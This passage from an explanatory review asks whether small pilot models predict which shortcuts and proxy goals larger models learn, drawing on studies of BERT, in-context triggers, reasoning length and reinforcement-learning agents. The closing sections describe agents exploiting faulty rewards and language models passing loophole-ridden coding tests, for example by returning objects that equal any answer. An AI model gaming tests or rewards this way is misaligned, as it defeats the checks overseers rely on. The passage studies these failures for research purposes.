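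There is less evidence from ordinary training data. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, looked for accidental correlations in the data that developers use to turn a language model into an assistant. For example, if the prompts in a coding dataset are unusually formal, a model may learn to treat formal language as a request for code. They searched six commercial models and Tülu 3, an assistant with public training data, for behaviours that appear in the wrong context, and found some in every model. In Tülu 3, they traced many of these failures to patterns in the training data. The results show no simple effect of size. On prompts from this search, Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 wrongly refused 100% and the larger Opus 4.5 only 1%, but the two used unnecessary code about equally often (28% and 32%). Their training data may differ too, so this comparison cannot isolate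 the effect of size.

### Near ties and chance

Part of any disagreement between a small and a large model is chance, because two runs of the same model can also disagree. In the Redwood study, retraining a model on the same data sometimes changed which feature it used, mostly when the two features were about equally strong. In about 40% of these near-tie runs, the fine-tuned model used neither feature and gave the same label to almost every passage. A developer whose only pilot run ended this way could wrongly conclude that neither feature was a problem.

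Small changes in the data could also change the winner of a near tie. When the researchers made the losing feature more intense, for example by making every sentence a lie, 58% of the near ties changed winner, while contests with wide margins kept the same winner.

### The HANS test and one hundred copies of BERT

The most detailed measurements of chance come from a test called HANS, which *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) introduced. It is for models trained on MNLI to judge whether a first sentence implies a second. HANS covers three shortcuts that work on most MNLI examples:

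- **Word overlap:** assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" would then imply "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence:** assume that a sentence implies any unbroken run of words within it. "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** assume that a sentence implies every complete clause within it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept".

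Half of the HANS examples are conflict cases. In the original test, BERT got 84% of ordinary MNLI examples right, but only 16% of the conflict cases for word overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents. After training on extra examples of every type in HANS, it scored 100% on all of them. The improvement was smaller on a separate set of word-overlap sentences, where accuracy on the conflict cases rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences and from 26% to 33% for long ones.

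McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT with different seeds. On ordinary examples, any two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. But on HANS, their accuracy on the word-overlap conflict cases ranged from 5% to 55%. The table gives the results for the five sentence types in that category.

| Conflict case | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
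| Prepositional phrase ("the judge behind the manager") | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause ("the banker who the tourists called") | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction ("the presidents and the tourists") | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive ("the senators were helped by the managers") | 0% | 1% | 4% |

All 100 copies failed on passive sentences, so a pilot with any one copy would have been enough to predict that failure in the others. On the other four sentence types, the result of a single pilot could have fallen almost anywhere from complete reliance on the shortcut to moderate success.

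According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies that did well on word overlap and those that did badly also lie in separate basins of the loss. A basin is a region of possible weights where the training error is low, surrounded by regions where it is higher. The seeds therefore seem to have led BERT to different solutions, not just more or less accurate versions of the same one.

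These results show roughly how many runs are needed to compare model sizes. Across the 100 copies, accuracy on the word-overlap conflict cases had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. If size had no effect and the large model varied as much as the small one, the gap between one run of each would have a standard deviation of about 17 points, so a gap of 30 points could easily be due to chance. With ten runs at each size, the standard deviation of the gap between the averages would be about 5 points.

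### Size differences larger than chance

Some differences between model sizes are too large to be chance. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) compared the base and large versions of several language models. The large versions had roughly three times as many parameters. They fine-tuned each model six times with different seeds and learning rates, and reported the median. After one pass through MNLI, the base version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, got 9.7% of the word-overlap conflict cases right, and the large version got 81.4%. This 72-point gap is wider than the whole range among McCoy and colleagues' copies. On ordinary examples, the large version was only two points better.

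The gap depended on the model and the task. For BERT, it was 24 points after one pass through the data. After six passes, RoBERTa's base version reached 76.8% and its large version 92.4%. In paraphrase recognition, both versions still failed on most of the conflict cases after six passes, with 21.9% and 23.9% correct.

Fewer than 0.1% of MNLI's training examples contradict the word-overlap shortcut, and Bandel and colleagues think larger models learn more from such rare examples. As indirect evidence, they found that large versions of models predicted improbable sentences much better than base versions did, and probable ones only slightly better. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that small models do worse than large ones mainly on rare tasks.

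*Generalization in NLI* (2021) also found that the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT did better on HANS than the base versions. But BERT-medium did no better than BERT-tiny, and both are smaller than the base version, so a developer who tested only very small models could miss the trend. The base version of RoBERTa was also more consistent than the large version of BERT, which may be because RoBERTa was pretrained for longer.

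### Larger models can be more consistent individually and differ more from one another

Increasing a model's size can also change how results vary between seeds. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. The training questions fitted both a simpler rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the correct English rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the simpler rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

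They trained 80 seeds at each size. Three-layer models clustered at around 70% on the conflict cases and applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had fully learned the wrong rule. Someone relying on a three-layer pilot would expect the larger model to score about 70% on these cases, when it is more likely to score close to 100% or close to 0%.

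The training data affect how often different seeds lead to different rules. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained six-layer models on the same question task and varied the other sentences in the data. Some of these sentences had a clause between subject and verb, which makes the correct rule more useful. Without any such sentences, none of the 50 seeds learned the correct rule. When 90% of the other sentences had such a clause and the rest were simpler, some of the runs that settled on a rule scored 100% and others scored 0%. The remaining runs kept switching between the rules during training. As in Redwood's near ties, the seed mattered most when the data did not clearly favour one rule.

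Larger models can also vary less between seeds than smaller ones. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues reset the last layers of two Qwen2.5 models and retrained them on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. The 0.5-billion-parameter model learned to answer in the required format with some seeds and failed almost completely with others. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned it with all 80 seeds. The results may differ from those on the question task because that task offers two rules that fit the training questions equally well, while the multiple-choice task has one right solution, which the larger model can learn more easily.

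### Chance in pretraining

McCoy and colleagues started all their copies from the same pretrained BERT, and suspected that the copies would vary even more if each had its own pretraining run. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested the effect of pretraining seeds on a much smaller scale. They pretrained 278 small models on facts about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities. The cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test examples mixed the two groups.

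The models' pretraining losses fell within a 5% band, but their accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 7% to 50%. Changing the fine-tuning seed made much less difference, except in models near the borderline between success and failure. The researchers also couldn't identify the good models by their pretraining loss, since only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalised best.

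The cause seems to be how the models represent the cities internally. When the researchers trained two weak models to reproduce a strong model's internal activity, their accuracy on mixed examples rose to 27% and 28%. Training them to reproduce its outputs left accuracy at 7%. Small and large models are pretrained separately, so they can differ in this way even if size has no effect.

Yang and Park found a similar spread in Pythia, a family of language models with ten public pretraining runs at each of two sizes. They tested whether the models could combine two facts learned separately. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% at 160 million parameters and from 30% to 54% at 410 million. The larger models did better overall, but their accuracy varied more between seeds.

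In larger models, the spread between seeds is less well measured. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech-recognition model on audiobook recordings. With 2 billion parameters, word error rates across six seeds differed by up to 0.04 percentage points on new audiobook recordings and 8.57 points on a more varied collection. With 8 billion parameters, three seeds differed by up to 0.06 points on the audiobooks and 2.66 on the varied collection. Three runs usually span a narrower range than six. After adjusting for this, the larger model's spread on the varied collection is roughly half the smaller one's, though three runs are too few to be sure.

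A developer can repeat a small pilot run many times, ideally including its pretraining, but will usually do the full run only once. If every pilot model follows the same feature by a wide margin, the full model will probably follow it too, unless size itself changes which feature a model follows. If the pilot models follow different features, the developer knows that both outcomes are possible but not which one the full run will produce.

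## Do larger language models pick up cues that smaller ones miss?

In the experiments so far, models learned their shortcuts in training. A language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights (in-context learning). For instance, a user might label four film reviews "positive" or "negative" and add a fifth for the model to label. These examples can also contain a shortcut. If both positive reviews happened to end with the word "movie", the model could label the fifth review by its sentiment, which is the core feature, or by its last word.

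### Planting a trigger in the prompt

*Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2023) planted shortcuts of this kind in prompts for two sizes of GPT-2 and four sizes of OPT, two families of open language models. Each prompt had four labelled examples, and the researchers added a trigger to the end of every example with one of the two labels. The trigger was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." To create conflict cases, they added the same trigger to test texts with the other label. The table averages the results over three sets of film and product reviews.

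| Model | Accuracy with no trigger | Points lost, word trigger | Points lost, sentence trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-base | 51.1% | 1.0 | 18.3 |
| GPT2-large | 62.3% | 33.7 | 50.2 |
| OPT-1.3B | 87.8% | 9.9 | 29.7 |
| OPT-2.7B | 85.3% | 6.1 | 34.4 |
| OPT-6.7B | 90.0% | 8.8 | 31.0 |
| OPT-13B | 93.3% | 20.2 | 33.2 |

The accuracy losses came from the link between trigger and label. When the trigger appeared only in the prompt or only in the test text, accuracy usually changed by less than five points. The models needed very little evidence to pick up this link. In prompts with eight examples, one example with the trigger caused a larger loss than four did.

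Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts in prompts, an example of inverse scaling, where larger models do worse on some measure than smaller ones. The most striking evidence is the word trigger in GPT-2, which lowered accuracy by an average of 1.04 points in the base model and 33.71 in the large model. But the base model was barely better than guessing even without a trigger, so it had almost no skill to lose. A model that gives nearly every text the same label will also look immune to triggers. Both GPT-2 models did this on a fourth dataset, of offensive posts, and the researchers excluded them from the results for that dataset. GPT2-base could follow a stronger cue, since the sentence trigger cut its accuracy on product reviews from 52.4% to 9.9%.

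The OPT models are a better test because all of them could do the task. With the word trigger, the largest model lost about twice as much as the smallest, but the two middle sizes lost less than either. With the sentence trigger, the average loss hardly changed with size, and on product reviews it fell from 49.8 points for OPT-1.3B to 34.6 for OPT-13B. GPT2-large, which is smaller than any of the OPT models, lost more than all of them with both triggers.

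A second task gives the claim even less support. The models had to find a film director's name in a sentence. In the prompt's examples, a marker stood on both sides of that name, but in the test sentences it surrounded an actor's name. The paper reports inverse scaling here too, but its results for OPT mostly show the opposite. When the marker was a word, the performance loss fell from 15.6 points in OPT-1.3B to 6.6 in OPT-13B.

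### Answering directly and reasoning step by step

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested models for shortcuts they had already learned in training. Its Shortcut Suite includes the three HANS shortcuts (word overlap, subsequence and constituent). The paper ran the suite on three sizes of Llama 2 chat, a family of open assistants, using four kinds of prompt. Some prompts contained three ordinary examples of the task, and some asked the model to reason step by step before answering. The table shows average accuracy on the conflict cases for the three shortcuts.

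| Prompt | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no examples | 37.3% | 16.3% | 43.1% |
| Direct answer, three examples | 56.0% | 24.3% | 2.8% |
| Step by step, no examples | 40.7% | 57.7% | 46.6% |
| Step by step, three examples | 38.2% | 40.3% | 52.9% |

Reliance on the shortcuts grew steadily with model size only when the prompt contained examples and asked for a direct answer. With those prompts, the 70-billion-parameter model accepted almost every second sentence that shared its words with the first. It got 57.8% right on a balanced set of ordinary examples with three possible answers, so it was not simply giving the same answer to everything. The 7-billion-parameter model got only 40.2% right on that set, where guessing would give 33%, so some of its apparent resistance to shortcuts may be due to a weak understanding of the task.

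When the models reasoned step by step with examples, the order reversed and the largest did best. In the newer Llama 3, step-by-step reasoning narrowed the smaller model's lead but did not eliminate it. Answering directly without examples, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 59.2% on the conflict cases and the 70-billion version scored 49.3%. With step-by-step reasoning, they scored 80.1% and 76.3%, and the smaller model still led by more than 17 points on one of the three shortcuts.

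The choice of examples can matter as much as size. GPT-3.5 scored 60.8% on the conflict cases with no examples and 23.8% after three ordinary ones. Ordinary examples seldom contradict the word-overlap shortcut, so they may have led the model to rely on it. When Yuan and colleagues took the examples from the shortcut tests instead, the score rose back to 60.5%. The most capable model in the study, GPT-4, did not follow the Llama 2 trend either. With three ordinary examples and a direct answer, it scored 87.5% and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral scored 63.5%, both far above the largest Llama 2.

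### Learning that "positive" means negative

Larger models might pick up more shortcuts from a prompt because they learn more from its examples in general. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested this by swapping the labels in the prompt, so that every positive review was marked "negative" and every negative one "positive". It scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that ignored the examples would keep its usual accuracy, and one that followed them would fall well below 50%.

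With 16 examples of each class, swapping the labels had little effect on small models' accuracy. Swapping all of them lowered the accuracy of text-davinci-002, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, from 90.3% to 22.5%. The best-controlled comparison of sizes is within Google's PaLM family, whose three models had the same training data. There too, only large models fell far below 50%, with accuracy as low as 31%. Large size did not guarantee such a drop, however. The largest GPT-3, with about 175 billion parameters, fell only to the level of guessing, and versions of PaLM that Google had further trained to follow instructions never fell below that level.

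Following swapped labels can be the right behavior, since a user might want "positive" to mean negative. But the same ability allows a model to adopt a rule that the user did not intend.

Small models have since turned out to respond more to swapped labels than these results suggested. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025), eight examples with swapped labels cut the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on film reviews from 92.5% to 47.4%. The paper concludes that models of this size cannot learn the swapped rule, because the model followed it only about half the time. Still, the 45-point drop shows that the examples had a large effect on the model's answers, even though the prompt also told it to classify each review by sentiment.

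*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) tested seven models with only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 16 datasets, and all of them moved towards the swapped labels. The paper counted a swapped answer as correct and measured the improvement over a prompt with no examples. A model that has learned the usual meanings scores low without examples, so it can improve and still not follow the new rule most of the time. The ability to follow swapped labels seems to grow gradually with size, and when it appears depends on the model and the number of examples.

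### Attending to more of the prompt

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, propose that a small model uses only the most important features of a prompt, while a large one also uses less important ones, including noise. They analyse a simplified attention network (attention is how a language model weighs the parts of its input) that learns a linear rule from *M* examples in its prompt. The network's size is its rank *r*, the number of independent input directions it can use. The best network of rank *r* uses the *r* directions in which the inputs vary most, so a smaller network's features are a subset of a larger one's, as in Huang and colleagues' model.

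Suppose that the correct answer depends only on directions that the smaller network already uses. Increasing the rank from *r* to *r*′ then raises the expected squared error by about

(*r*′ − *r*) × (*S* + σ²) / *M*

where *S* is the variance of the correct answers and σ² is the amount of random noise in the labels. For example, let *S* and σ² both be 1, and let the rank grow from 2 to 6. With 16 examples, the error rises by 4 × 2/16 = 0.5, which is half the variance of the answers themselves. With 160 examples, it rises by only 0.05.

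The extra error arises because, in a short prompt, an irrelevant feature will partly match the labels by chance. A network that covers the feature uses this match in its predictions, while a network that doesn't cover it is unaffected. If the answer does depend on the extra directions, a larger network gains accuracy by using them, so the formula does not imply that larger models are worse overall.

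Unlike this kind of noise, a planted trigger matches the labels perfectly, so adding more examples with the trigger would not average it out. The theory can explain why a large model might use a trigger that a small one ignores. But once both models cover the trigger, the theory doesn't clearly explain why the larger one would rely on it more, which may be why the losses in OPT were so uneven.

Shi and colleagues also looked for the effect in real models. They added irrelevant sentences from a set of maths problems to film reviews and measured attention in the final layer of Llama 2. Across 100 prompts, the 13-billion-parameter model attended mainly to the review, while the 70-billion-parameter model attended to both sentences. This fits the proposal, but attention to a sentence does not show that it changed the answer, so the result is better evidence that the larger model represents the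 irrelevant sentence than that it relies on it.

Larger models can also be less prone to linking unrelated attributes. *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination* (2025) measured how strongly a model's predictions about one attribute of a person correlate with its predictions about another, such as hobby and mother's name. These spurious correlations were much stronger in GPT2-Medium, the smallest model tested, than in larger ones. Size may not be the only cause, because GPT2-Medium is also much older than most of the others. A 3-billion-parameter Llama behaved much like an 8-billion-parameter one.

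### When longer reasoning makes a distraction worse

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their working at length before they answer. Developers can scale the length of this working as well as the number of parameters. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, a few steps of reasoning usually reduced reliance on shortcuts, but longer reasoning can increase it.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models trivial questions surrounded by irrelevant material. One prompt stated that the user had an apple and an orange, added some statements about probability, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the researchers asked it to reason for longer. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable. When DeepSeek R1 chose its own reasoning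 length, its accuracy with five distractors was about 70% for its shortest answers and 30% for its longest. The extra length may not have caused the errors, because a model that has gone wrong may also keep writing for longer. R1 showed no such decline when the researchers set the length.

Another of their tasks tested spurious features directly by having models predict students' grades from habits such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Hours of study correlated with the real grades at 0.73, far more strongly than any other feature. Without examples, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to study and more to sleep and stress as its reasoning grew longer, and its predictions got worse. Other models varied, and one improved. This shift largely disappeared when the prompt included the habits and grades of 8 or 16 other students, unlike in the Shortcut Suite, where ordinary examples made a shortcut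 worse.

Longer reasoning and more parameters cause different failures. Gema and colleagues also tested models on tasks from an earlier public contest for finding tasks on which larger models do worse. Longer reasoning did little harm on these tasks. A small model that reasons at length is therefore a poor stand-in for a large model that answers briefly, and vice versa.

### Does the trend still hold?

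Recent tests do not support a general rule that larger language models are more easily misled by their prompts. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distracting text to 11 sets of tasks and tested seven reasoning models. The most harmful distractors were passages written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. With these passages, the three smallest models (4, 8 and 30 billion parameters) lost 36% to 45% of their average accuracy across the 11 sets, while the other four, which included gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost 21% to 29%. The paper reports larger drops, up to 80.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model, because it uses a harmonic mean, which weights low scores more heavily. The models differ in training as well as size, and a distracting passage is not quite the same as a cue that predicts the label, but these results run against the trend that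 Tang and colleagues reported.

Inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse than smaller ones, still occurs on some problems. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, compared 31 models, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from standard tests. Large models did better on 48.1% of the problems and small ones on 7.7%. Hakim attributes the small models' advantage to wordiness in the large ones. On the problems where small models had done better, telling four large models to answer briefly raised their accuracy from 40.2% to 66.5%, while three small models lost about three points.

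Hakim did not plant any shortcuts, so the study bears only indirectly on whether large models rely on them more. It may also overstate the effect of brevity. Hakim used problems on which large models had done badly with the usual prompt, so almost any new prompt would probably have raised their scores somewhat. Hakim also chose the four large models partly because they tended to overelaborate. But the experiment shows that a large model can do worse than a small one on a problem the large model can solve.

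A narrower version of the 2023 claim still holds. From a few examples, a larger model can learn a rule that a smaller one misses, even if the rule is accidental. Whether the larger model also relies more on such a rule depends on the cue, the examples and how much the model reasons before answering. If a pilot model does not respond to a trigger, that is weak evidence that the full model won't either, especially if the pilot can barely do the task. If a small model is easily distracted, a larger one may be less so.

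This uncertainty matters less to a developer than uncertainty about shortcuts learned in training, because once the large model exists, the developer can test it on conflict cases with the actual prompt and reasoning length, and can replace a misleading example in the prompt without retraining.

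## Do larger reinforcement-learning agents settle on different proxy goals?

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, and training makes the ones that lead to reward more likely. A reward, like a set of labels, can fit more than one rule, so the agent may learn a proxy goal instead of the intended one. Most studies that compare agents of different sizes examine a related problem, in which the reward itself is faulty, and their results conflict.

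### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. After training on 100,000 randomly generated levels, the agents reached it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

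This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one the reward defined. Here the coin is the core feature, the end of the level is the shortcut, and a level with a moved coin is a conflict case. When only 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents went for the coin far more often.

A single agent can contain two different proxies. The CoinRun agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest next to the end wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. The actor had learned to move right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent passed through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was higher just before the wall than beyond it. The actor and critic had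 trained on the same levels and shared one image-processing network, so a pilot and a full run could also share many visual features and still differ in their proxy goals.

### A wrong goal or a faulty reward

The reward in CoinRun was correct, because the agent received it only for reaching the coin. Reward hacking is a different failure, in which the agent exploits a gap between the reward and what the designers wanted. Langosco and colleagues suggest telling the two apart by scoring the agent's behaviour on the training reward, since an agent that exploits a faulty reward will score well and one that runs past the coin will not.

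Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent is capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. This matters when comparing agents of different sizes. If a small agent misses a moved coin because it cannot make the jump, the failure is not evidence about its goal. Large models can also misgeneralise. The researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples in which it had to ask the user for two unknown values before working out a sum. When they then asked it for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was.

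Another of their experiments shows how a cheap pilot with very short episodes could produce a proxy goal that the full run would not. Agents on a grid earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught them, and they could pick up shields for protection. Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps of an episode. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

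### Which proxies do agents prefer?

Agents seem to favour the same kinds of cue as classifiers. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour rather than shape, as Hermann and Lampinen's image networks did.

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested this preference in GPT-2. The model continued film reviews and was rewarded for positive text if the prompt contained a core feature, and for negative text otherwise. A shortcut feature usually appeared alongside the core feature. The reward always depended on the core feature, so the experiment tests which cue the agent uses, rather than the effect of a faulty reward.

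They measured how easily GPT-2 could detect each feature by the number of bits a probe needed to encode whether it was present, so a lower number means an easier feature. They then varied the share of training prompts that had the shortcut without the core feature. The table shows roughly what share the model needed before it earned high reward on new prompts of that kind.

| Core feature | Shortcut | Bits, core | Bits, shortcut | Share needed |
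|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Opening hyphen | 907 | 171 | 50% |
| High rating out of 10 | The word "review" | 207 | 117 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Opening "A" | 174 | 113 | 1% |
| Opening hyphen | Even number of spaces near the start | 159 | 897 | None |

The model needed more counterexamples when the core feature was harder to detect relative to the shortcut, which matches the role of availability in classifiers. But the counterexamples did not always teach the core feature. On prompts with the core feature but not the shortcut, they clearly helped only in the rating task.

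The paper also gives a little evidence that feature measurements transfer between model sizes. The researchers lacked the hardware to measure the features in a larger version of GPT-2, so they used the measurements from the small version. These correlated with the reward the larger model earned on conflict cases after its own training. The result comes from only a few pairs of features, but it agrees with the finding that feature rankings largely carry over between language models of different sizes.

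### Training on the levels where the proxy fails

The developer can also change which goal wins by choosing the training levels. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, compare two ways of doing this. Ordinary training draws levels at fixed frequencies and maximises the average reward. Minimax regret training looks for the levels with the highest regret, defined as

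regret = best achievable reward − reward the agent earns

and trains the agent on those. Suppose that the intended goal is to reach some cheese, which is usually in the corner of a maze. An agent that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is somewhere else, so minimax regret training keeps returning to mazes where the cheese has moved.

The paper proves that the choice between training for average reward and training for minimax regret matters when the proxy and the intended goal rarely conflict. Let α be the share of training levels where they conflict, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1. An agent that always follows the proxy loses at most α on average, so training that stops within ε of the best possible average can produce such an agent if ε is at least α. Under minimax regret, an agent within ε of the optimum is also within ε of the best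 achievable reward on any mix of levels, so it cannot follow the proxy on levels where doing so would lose more than ε.

This is one reason a pilot and a full run might differ under ordinary training. Suppose the goals conflict in 1% of levels, and following the proxy in those levels loses the whole reward, which lowers the average by 0.01. A pilot that ends 0.02 below the best possible average could then be following the proxy in every level, but a full run that ends 0.005 below it could not. If the goals never conflict in the training levels, however, better optimisation doesn't rule out the proxy. The theorem also shows only which goals training permits, not which of them a particular network will learn.

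The researchers varied the share of conflict levels in three maze games from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, agents in two of the games pursued the proxy goal until about 10% of levels contained a conflict. In the third, where a dish usually marked the position of the cheese, 1% was enough to prevent this. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough, so a developer cannot assume that a percentage that works in one environment will work in another.

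The minimax methods usually needed fewer conflict levels. The best one edited existing levels to make new ones and used the exact regret, which the researchers could calculate for these simple games. Agents trained with it learned the intended goal in every game, even when only one level in 100,000 was a conflict level. But when the same method had to estimate regret from the agent's past scores, it did worse than ordinary training in a game where agents earned reward only for opening chests and the proxy goal was to collect keys. In levels with few chests, agents rarely got a high score by chance, so the method underestimated how much better they could have done.

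### The missing comparison of sizes

None of these game studies varied the size of the network, and no known study compares proxy goals across network sizes in CoinRun or a similar game. Such a comparison could take little computing time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) simplified the maze with the yellow line, which cut a training run from 40 hours of GPU time to 40 minutes, and trained 100 agents with different seeds. Training 20 seeds at each of three network sizes would take as much GPU time as one of the original runs, if networks of each size took about 40 minutes to train.

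The comparison would need to measure more than one goal per agent. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, a 3.5-million-parameter network trained with cheese near the top right corner. The agent pursued different goals in different contexts, and its internal activity represented them redundantly in many places. Two agents might therefore both seek the corner in some mazes and the cheese in others, and differ only in which mazes lead them to seek each one.

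Looking inside the networks could help explain such differences. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) analysed how a CoinRun agent processed the screen. The researchers then edited the network based on this analysis and checked which hazards made the edited agents fail. Their diversity hypothesis, which does not cover network size, is that agents become easier to interpret as their training environments become more varied. They supported it by measuring how interpretability relates to generalisation. If this is right, a pilot trained on fewer levels could be harder to interpret than the full run, even at the same network size.

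### Larger agents and faulty rewards

Researchers have studied agents of different sizes much more in cases where the reward is faulty. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty rewards across four simulations: road traffic, social distancing in an epidemic, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained each agent on a faulty (proxy) reward, then scored it on a true reward that represented what the designers wanted. Within each simulation, they varied the networks' width and depth, which changed the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

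For five of the nine rewards, larger agents earned less true reward. In four of those, the true reward fell sharply at a particular size and the agents' behaviour visibly changed, which the paper calls a phase transition.

In one such case, cars join a motorway from a slip road. The agent controls some of the cars, and simulated human drivers control the rest. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller agents merged into the traffic, slowing the other cars slightly. Larger agents stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. This let the many cars already on the motorway keep their speed, which raised the average but left the people in the stopped cars stuck.

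Suppose, with invented numbers, 20 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 travel at 20 metres per second and cover 6 kilometres in 300 seconds. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 24 metres per second and finish in 250 seconds, while the stopped car is still waiting when the simulation ends after an hour. Stopping raises the average speed from 20 to 22.9 metres per second, but it also raises the average journey time from 300 to about 410 seconds.

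A developer who ran only the smaller agents would have seen them merge and might have concluded that the reward was sound. Checking the correlation between the two rewards would not always have revealed the problem either. It was negative in the motorway case but positive in most of the others, even where larger agents exploited the proxy.

Pan and colleagues also tried flagging larger agents whose choices differed from those of a small reference agent. They measured how often each detector rated a harmful agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one, where guessing would give 50%. In the motorway case, where the reference agent had only four hidden units, the three detectors scored 53%, 55% and 71%. The best scores in the other cases were between 75% and 89%, but no detector worked well in all of them.

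Kinds of capability other than size also affected the true reward. In Riverraid, where the proxy reward penalised jerky movement too lightly, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic simulation, giving the cars finer control over their acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true one. In the epidemic simulation, more testing gave the agent better information about infections but slightly lowered the true reward, which included a political cost that the proxy left out.

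Larger agents did not always do worse on the true reward. In another version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger agents steered better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more points. In the diabetes simulation, larger agents lowered the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, which made the treatment more expensive. Whether they did worse depends on whose interests the true reward represents.

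In all these simulations, small and large agents trained on the same faulty reward, and the larger ones often found better ways to earn it. A small pilot may therefore miss problems with the reward, but these results are not evidence that larger agents would learn a different proxy goal when the reward is correct.

### Cheating on coding tests

Developers now often train language models to write programs by rewarding them when the programs pass automated tests. If the tests have loopholes, this reward is also faulty. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, deliberately left three loopholes in the tests. One let a program pass by returning a special object that counts as equal to any expected answer. They counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the faulty tests and less than 10% on a complete set that they did not use for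 the reward.

They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder in the same way. After training, they showed each model the same set of hacks and asked about each one whether the program solved the task, whether limited tests would accept it, and how it could pass despite being wrong. The last column gives the share of hacks for which the model clearly addressed all three questions.

| Parameters | Solutions that were hacks | Hacks the model could explain |
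|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 8% | 10% |
| 7 billion | 48% | 62% |
| 14 billion | 65% | 78% |

A pilot with only the smallest model would have made the tests look almost safe from hacking. The rise at 7 billion parameters is not limited to one model family, since models of similar size from two other families reached hack rates of 45% to 50%. But three sizes are too few to tell whether hacking rises steadily or jumps at a threshold. The paper lists a 32-billion-parameter model among those trained, but its size comparison stops at 14 billion.

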